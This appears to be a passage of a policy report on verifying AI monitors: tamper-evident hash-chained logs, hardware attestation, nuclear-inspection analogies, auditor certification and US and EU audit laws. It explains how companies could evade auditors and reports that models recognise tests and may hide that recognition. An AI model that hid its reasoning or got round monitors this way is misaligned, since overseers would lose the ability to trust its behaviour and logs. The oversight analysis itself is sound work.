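In a toy version, a monitor records four alarms with severities of 3, 9, 2 and 4. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of 37 times the sum of the previous fingerprint and the alarm's severity. If the chain starts at 100, the first fingerprint comes from 37 × (100 + 3) = 3,811, which gives 811. The second comes from 37 × (811 + 9) = 30,340, which gives 340.

Later, someone at the company wants to hide the serious alarm and changes the 9 to a 1:

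| Entry | Original severity | Original fingerprint | Altered severity | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 811 | 3 | 811 |
| 2 | 9 | 340 | 1 | 044 |
| 3 | 2 | 654 | 2 | 702 |
| 4 | 4 | 346 | 4 | 122 |

The change affects every later fingerprint. An auditor who already has the original final fingerprint, 346, can recalculate the chain from the altered log, get 122 instead, and know that the log has changed. The auditor could also detect the deletion of the second entry, because the chain would then end in 145. The auditor only needs to keep one number, however long the log is.

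Anyone could defeat this toy rule with a little arithmetic. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different logs that produce the same fingerprint.

The method works only if the auditor receives the fingerprint before the company alters the log. If the company keeps all the fingerprints, it can change the 9 to a 1, recalculate the chain and present 122 as the original result. If it sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

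A hash chain protects only what is in the log. If the monitor gave a serious incident a severity of 1, the chain preserves that mistake. If an agent ran on a machine that didn't report to the log, there is no entry to protect. The company could also keep two logs, one for its engineers and one for the auditor, each with a valid chain. A hash chain can therefore show that a log hasn't changed since a certain time, but auditors need other evidence that it was accurate and complete at that time.

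### Hardware attestation

Auditors might also want proof that the monitor they tested is the one actually running. Hardware attestation can provide this through a chip with a secret key that its manufacturer built in:

1. The auditor sends the machine a new random number, so that the company can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that the machine has loaded.
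3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that this machine loaded the approved version of the monitor. If an engineer had changed even one rule built into that version, the fingerprint would be different. But a bad monitor would also pass the check if it were the approved version. The check also doesn't cover machines that the auditor doesn't know about, or show whether the monitor is receiving the agent's real actions.

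The auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. This is harder when the company under audit has the chip in its own building, because researchers with physical access have extracted secret keys from some chips of this kind. An audit at AAL-4 would therefore include taking sample hardware apart to look for tampering.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras and seals in nuclear facilities to monitor material between inspections. The operator controls the building, so inspectors have to be sure that nobody has replaced a seal or fed a camera old pictures. The operator also wants to be sure that the equipment is safe and doesn't record secrets.

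Inspectors call their side of the problem authentication. The IAEA's traditional metal seals had a unique pattern of scratches inside. The agency photographed the pattern before using a seal, then compared the photograph with the seal that inspectors brought back. Modern cameras sit in cases that reveal tampering, and they sign their images digitally. Inspectors also prefer to collect data as close to the sensor as possible, since any equipment in between could alter it. For an AI agent, this would mean recording each command as it leaves the agent, before any software can filter or summarise it.

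The operator's worries become more serious when the equipment measures a secret object. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check that a container held plutonium from weapons without revealing a warhead's design. They developed an "information barrier" that kept the detailed measurements inside the device and showed inspectors only whether the object passed. But inspectors who see only that result have to trust the device completely, and the host has to trust that it reveals nothing else.

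One solution is for both sides to examine the design, and for the inspectors to choose at random which copies to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host supplies 20 devices and has rigged ten of them. If the inspectors dismantle five at random, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one rigged device. If the host has rigged only two, the chance falls to 45%, but the host can't be confident that the inspectors will install a rigged device where the host needs one.

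An AI company and its auditors could use a similar arrangement. The company could put a model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, and the auditors would add their test questions. Only the agreed results would come out, so the auditors could test the model without seeing it or showing the company their questions.

Nuclear safeguards are an imperfect comparison for AI monitoring. A camera above a fuel pool only has to show whether anyone moved the fuel, but whether an AI agent behaved well is much harder to settle with a simple check. An AI model is also a file that people can copy, unlike plutonium. And the IAEA has inspection rights under international agreements, whereas most AI assessors depend on an invitation.

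### What AI assessors use today

AI assessors have so far made little use of methods such as verifying hash-chained logs or attested hardware. The public accounts of the 2026 assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI describe interviews, transcripts and access to internal systems, but no such verification. METR and Redwood Research, for example, questioned OpenAI about its records of the Hugging Face attack but had to rely on its answers.

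Secure enclaves have reached the trial stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested software from OpenMined in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Hash chains are old and cheap, so companies could adopt them for their monitors' logs much sooner than they could prepare for a full AAL-3 audit. An assessor can receive a fingerprint of the log every hour without learning anything confidential. If a serious incident happens months later, investigators would at least know whether anyone had altered the log after the assessor received its fingerprint.

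### Whether more access means more confidence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the argument about timing is sound.

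*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title and asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Under ISAE 3000, assessors judge evidence by its quantity and quality, and access guarantees neither. An assessor might have permission to read ten million transcripts but read only 100 that the company picked out. Another might have only API access but run 3,000 well-chosen tests. For a narrow claim about how the released model behaves, the second assessor probably has the better evidence.

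Access is most obviously valuable when it reveals a problem. A single genuine log entry can prove that a monitor failed, even if the assessor read nothing else. When an assessor finds nothing, readers need to know how likely the assessor was to find a problem if there was one. That likelihood can vary even when the level of access is the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious flaw. If an embedded team had only a 10% chance of finding such a flaw in six weeks, a clean report reduces the probability of a flaw to 47%. If the team had an 80% chance, a clean report reduces it to 17%.

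An outside assessor is a monitor too, and someone could measure what share of flaws it misses. A company's directors could have ten realistic flaws planted in a copy of its monitoring system and count how many the assessor finds. The result would depend on how closely the planted flaws resembled real ones, but readers would learn more from it than from a list of the systems the assessor could log in to.

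How assessors use their access affects the strength of the evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to check a developer's own assessment. In replication, assessors rerun the developer's tests, which can expose coding errors or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. In a methodology review, they ask whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a test of general biology may not show whether a model can help make a weapon. Such a review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. In a holistic review, assessors examine whether the evidence supports the developer's final conclusion.

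These three checks cover different failures, so an assessor with employee-like access who did only one would leave obvious gaps. For example, a replicated result may be accurate but irrelevant, and a well-designed test may contain a bug.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because more things can vary. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to look at the company as a whole. Both positions are reasonable, because a narrow test can give a precise answer to a question that doesn't matter much, while a broad assessment addresses the important question less precisely. An assessor can do both, as long as the report doesn't imply that the narrow test's precision applies to the whole company.

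Access to a model's reasoning can help assessors judge how far to trust test results they already have. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and Apollo Research lists Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 among those that have. An assessor who can read this reasoning knows to give less weight to good behaviour in those tests. But a lack of such remarks doesn't show that a result is reliable, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised one.

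More access usually increases the confidence an assessor can reach. But how much confidence a report deserves depends on what the assessor examined, how they chose it and how likely they were to notice a problem.

### How quickly a finding expires

Even strong evidence describes a company only at a particular time. Suppose a company makes one change a week that could affect its monitoring, such as a new model, a different alarm threshold or an extra permission for its agents. If each change has, for illustration, a 10% chance of making an earlier finding untrue, the finding has a 39% chance of still being true after nine weeks and a 25% chance after 13. METR's report on four AI companies described the period up to mid-March 2026 and appeared about nine weeks later. With changes this frequent, a report could be out of date before anyone outside the company reads it.

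A finding about how a board makes safety decisions may hold for a year, but a miss rate may become outdated as soon as the agent's model changes. The periodic assessments that Brundage and colleagues want would therefore cover governance and other things that change slowly, once or twice a year, while automated checks would track the settings and behaviour that change from day to day.

Findings about the past stay valid longer than findings about the present. If assessors establish that a company rewarded a model for hiding mistakes during a particular training run, this remains true of that run whatever the company does next, whereas a claim that a current monitor is reliable can become outdated. Reports should separate the two kinds of finding, because readers may otherwise mistake an accurate account of past conditions for a description of current ones.

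An assessor could help readers tell whether a finding still applies by publishing a fingerprint of the exact model, monitor and settings tested. If attested hardware later reports a different fingerprint, the company has changed something. But correcting a spelling mistake in the monitor's instructions changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the model does. The finding might last only a few days if every change cancelled it, but a company that decided which changes mattered could keep using a favourable finding for too long.

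Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new assessment. A practical rule would be to list in advance the changes to a monitor that always require one, such as a new underlying model, a higher alarm threshold or access to more sensitive data. For smaller changes, an automated system could rerun a fixed set of tests and alert the assessor if the miss rate rose. These tests would become less useful as developers tuned the monitor to pass them, so the assessor would have to keep adding new ones that the company hadn't seen.

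## Who certifies the monitors

Most customers cannot repeat an assessor's work, so they have to decide whether to trust the assessor. In many industries a second organisation checks the assessor, and sometimes a third checks the second.

### Where the chain ends

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Schellman, an American audit firm, examined the company and issued the certificate. ANAB, a private accreditation body, had checked that Schellman was competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies from other countries review ANAB, and it helps review them.

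In the European Union, each government appoints a single national accreditation body, so the chain of certification reaches a public authority. In the United States, the chain may end with private bodies that review one another, unless a law or a government agency relies on the certificate. Only voters and courts, which can order compensation, are above the government. Nobody at the top of the chain has proved that they are reliable, so the system also depends on accidents, complaints and journalists to expose what every checker missed.

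Each organisation in the chain checks only a sample of the work below it. Suppose a certifier issues 200 certificates a year and ten of them are unsound. If the accreditation body reads ten of the certificate files at random, it has about a 41% chance of picking at least one unsound one, and even then it might not notice the problem.

### Certifying a product, an organisation or a person

A hospital that wants to buy a monitor for its coding agent might see three kinds of credential. A product certificate would show that a particular version of the monitor met a standard. Accreditation would show that the organisation that tested it was competent and impartial, and a personal certificate would show that an auditor had passed an exam. None of these can replace the others. For example, an accredited organisation might send an inexperienced employee, or an excellent auditor might work for a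 firm that lets clients rewrite its reports.

Three international standards set requirements for the organisations:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Organisations that inspect a particular item or process | Competent inspectors, documented methods, records, a stated degree of independence, and insurance or reserves to cover liability |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Organisations that certify products, processes or services | A final decision by someone who did not do the evaluation, no consultancy for the client on the certified product, and continued checks if the product carries a certification mark |
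| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who understand AI and enough time for the audit, on top of the general rules for certifying management systems |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of these standards written for AI, but it has the least to do with how well a monitor performs. A company can have a well-run process for managing AI risks and still use a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions. Schellman's certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI, so a customer can't use it to judge auto mode.

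A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 could judge the monitor itself, but it would need a product standard to apply, and no widely accepted standard sets how many failures an agent's monitor may miss. ISO/IEC 17020 is probably the most useful of the three currently because it allows inspectors to rely on professional judgement. An assessor that tests monitors could therefore seek accreditation for its methods and impartiality before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

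Credentials for individuals are also new. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, launched one for AI auditing in 2025. An exam can test whether someone knows how to plan an audit, but not whether they would find a gap that an agent's developers missed.

### How often licensed auditors fall short

Financial auditors have had licences, exams and detailed standards for decades, and a public body inspects their work and publishes results. Congress created this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It can fine or ban the audit firms it inspects, which are those that audit companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the board.

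The board's report on its 2024 inspections found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share was down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

These percentages don't measure how often auditors miss errors, since an auditor who skips a check may still approve accurate accounts. The board also selects many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. But the largest firms have more money, experience and legal exposure than any AI assessor, and one in five of their inspected audits still fell short. A government that licenses AI assessors should expect a good deal of inadequate work and plan to inspect for it.

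The inspections do at least show how common the problem is and whether it is improving. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI assessors.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. A notified body is an outside organisation that a European government authorises to assess products before sale.

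According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. They never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French health inspectors found it in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

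TÜV maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. The Court held that those rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, while a French appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

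The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and replaced its medical device law in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Experts from the European Commission and other countries join the national authority when it assesses a notified body.

An AI company could defeat the old arrangement just as easily. If assessors announce that they will examine a monitor in the second week of March, the company could lower the monitor's alarm threshold for that week and put its best staff on duty. Assessors who pick recorded sessions at random from the previous six months would be harder to fool. They can also find gaps in a monitor's log by checking it against billing records, just as inspectors could have discovered the silicone from PIP's purchase records.

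Fewer organisations qualified under the reform's stricter rules, and manufacturers had to wait for assessments. In 2023 the EU gave many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because the notified bodies couldn't assess them all in time.

### What the laws require of AI assessors

AI rules differ most in whether a company must hire an assessor and in who decides whether the assessor is good enough.

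| Regime | Must a company hire an assessor? | Who approves the assessor? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | The company, within the law's criteria | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency | Agency rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but anyone selling certain audits must register | Nobody tests auditors before they register | January 2029 |
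| EU AI Act | Only for some high-risk systems | A national authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Usually, if it signed the code | The company, within the code's criteria | Since August 2025 |
| White House Accord | It has promised to, but no law requires it | The company | Signed in September 2026 |

#### Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 by votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). As of July, SB 315 was the only American AI law to require a third-party audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

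According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must check both the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, adds in its summary that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes that the developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

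A compliance audit doesn't necessarily show that a company's safeguards are good. The law requires each large developer to write its own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises that staff will review every alarm within a day. An auditor could confirm that they did so even if the monitor raised no alarm for 40% of dangerous actions.

The Illinois law requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards, but AI assessors are still developing theirs, so two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work.

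Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, but officials might need to open a separate investigation to see it. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them, and people who suffer harm can't sue under the law.

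#### California's designation and register

California's governor signed two laws about assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary mark of quality. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them.

The agency has to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the assessed company's control. An organisation may accept market-rate fees from a company it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the result. This bars companies from directly paying for a favourable result, although in Gujarat the hope of another contract was enough to corrupt the audits. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes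 in their funding.

SB 813 gives them no right of access to a company, and no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to one of the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive. This might persuade some companies to commission audits, since a good report could help them in court.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An embedded assessment of whether models try to evade their monitors would probably not count unless it also checked such controls.

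To register, auditors submit their contact details, any accreditations, the standards they use and the basis for any claims they make about their accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors then have to follow several rules:

- They may not audit a system that they helped to design or operate.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
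- The people who carry out an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are working on it.
- Their report must state what they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access or evidence.
- They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait a year after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final version lets them start job talks as soon as the audit is over, so the conflict of interest remains.

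Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must not punish employees who report them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead of many of these requirements, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board.

The requirement to disclose gaps in access is probably the most useful part of the law. Auditors still have no right to see a company's records, but they can't let readers assume they saw everything.

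#### Notified bodies and the European code

The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, as medical device law does. They must be independent of the developers they assess and of those developers' competitors, have enough expert staff, and carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability. They may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They have more access than the American state laws provide, since they can examine training and test data and, if other methods are not enough, the model itself.

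But few developers will need a notified body. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, the developer checks its own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. *The National Law Review* reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

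A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's most serious risks. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, maintain suitable security and protect confidential information.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic while assessors are scarce, but a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

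#### The White House Accord

The Accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 deals with monitors more directly than the state laws do. Each company promises to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The text, quoted in part in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, also calls for an internal team to check the same systems and an independent board committee to receive both sets of reports.

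The Accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the rules for their own assessment.

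The text leaves open the possibility that these steps could become law. A company that takes the promise seriously could adopt California's rules on independence and gaps in access now, since the Accord doesn't prevent it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal licences for assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Unlike the Illinois law, the bill separates checking whether a company follows its safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough.

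Under the July version, a company would need an annual compliance audit if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. The largest companies would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds for this group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the organisation would judge whether following the company's framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when staff use the model internally.

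A new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. Applicants would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry. Licensed organisations could lose their licence if they misrepresented important facts or lost that independence. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), developers who broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

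OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill was not close to becoming law by the start of December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

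Democrats will control the House and the committee that handles the bill from January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The new version may differ a lot. Saxena reported that the July bill would move the frontier safety laws of Illinois and other states to the federal level, which could displace the Illinois audits. The version Politico described would override only weaker state laws, and would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

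### Whether to license assessors now

Registration in California involves no test of skill. Designation will involve one, but no company has to use a designated organisation. A licence would combine the two, so that only assessors who had passed a test could do certain work, and a regulator could stop them from doing it.

One reason to start soon is that auditors will carry out the Illinois audits in 2028 whether or not any government has checked that they are able to, and a developer could choose the least demanding auditor who meets the law's criteria. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write detailed tests into law. It wants the government to set the goal, license competing organisations to find the best methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work proves inadequate.

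Opponents reply that nobody yet knows what a good assessor does. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, she warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". Brundage and colleagues' estimate that the two highest AI Assurance Levels were not yet feasible gives this objection some support. No assessor can certify an AI system as safe, but licensing might also lead the public to believe that a licensed assessor can.

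The immaturity of AI science is a good argument against licensing assessors to make broad claims about safety, but a weaker one against rules for their conduct. A regulator can still require assessors to keep records, disclose what they couldn't examine and refuse to audit their own work. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. If regulators wait, nobody will be able to recreate the records that companies didn't keep in 2026.

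Competition between assessors could make matters worse, because companies choose their own assessors and may prefer the most lenient. Fathom would address this by holding assessors accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work quickly. Suppose a lenient assessor's mistakes raise a company's annual risk of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The company would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the regulator would then have no bad outcome to act on. Regulators would have to inspect the assessors' work directly, as the accounting board does.

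Another worry is that too few assessors would qualify. The newsletter Amuse on X gives the hypothetical example of a system in which only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The delays for medical devices show that this can happen. The FRONTIER Act's high thresholds reduce the danger for small companies, and the bill would have a federal watchdog examine the market for assessors every year. A shortage could still delay the largest developers, although they have the most money to help assessors expand.

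Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Government reviewers wouldn't need to please a client, but the government would have to hire from the same small group of experts as private assessors, usually at lower pay. It could instead keep a smaller staff to recheck some of the assessors' work.

The most convincing approach is to license assessors for narrow tasks that a regulator can test. Laboratories already take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows. A regulator could similarly plant flaws in a copy of a monitoring system and require applicants to find at least eight out of ten. If the flaws were equally hard to find, an assessor that typically finds nine in ten would pass about 93% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 5% of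 the time. The regulator would need new flaws for each test, but it could limit each licence to what the assessor had shown it could do, such as finding gaps in the monitoring of coding agents.
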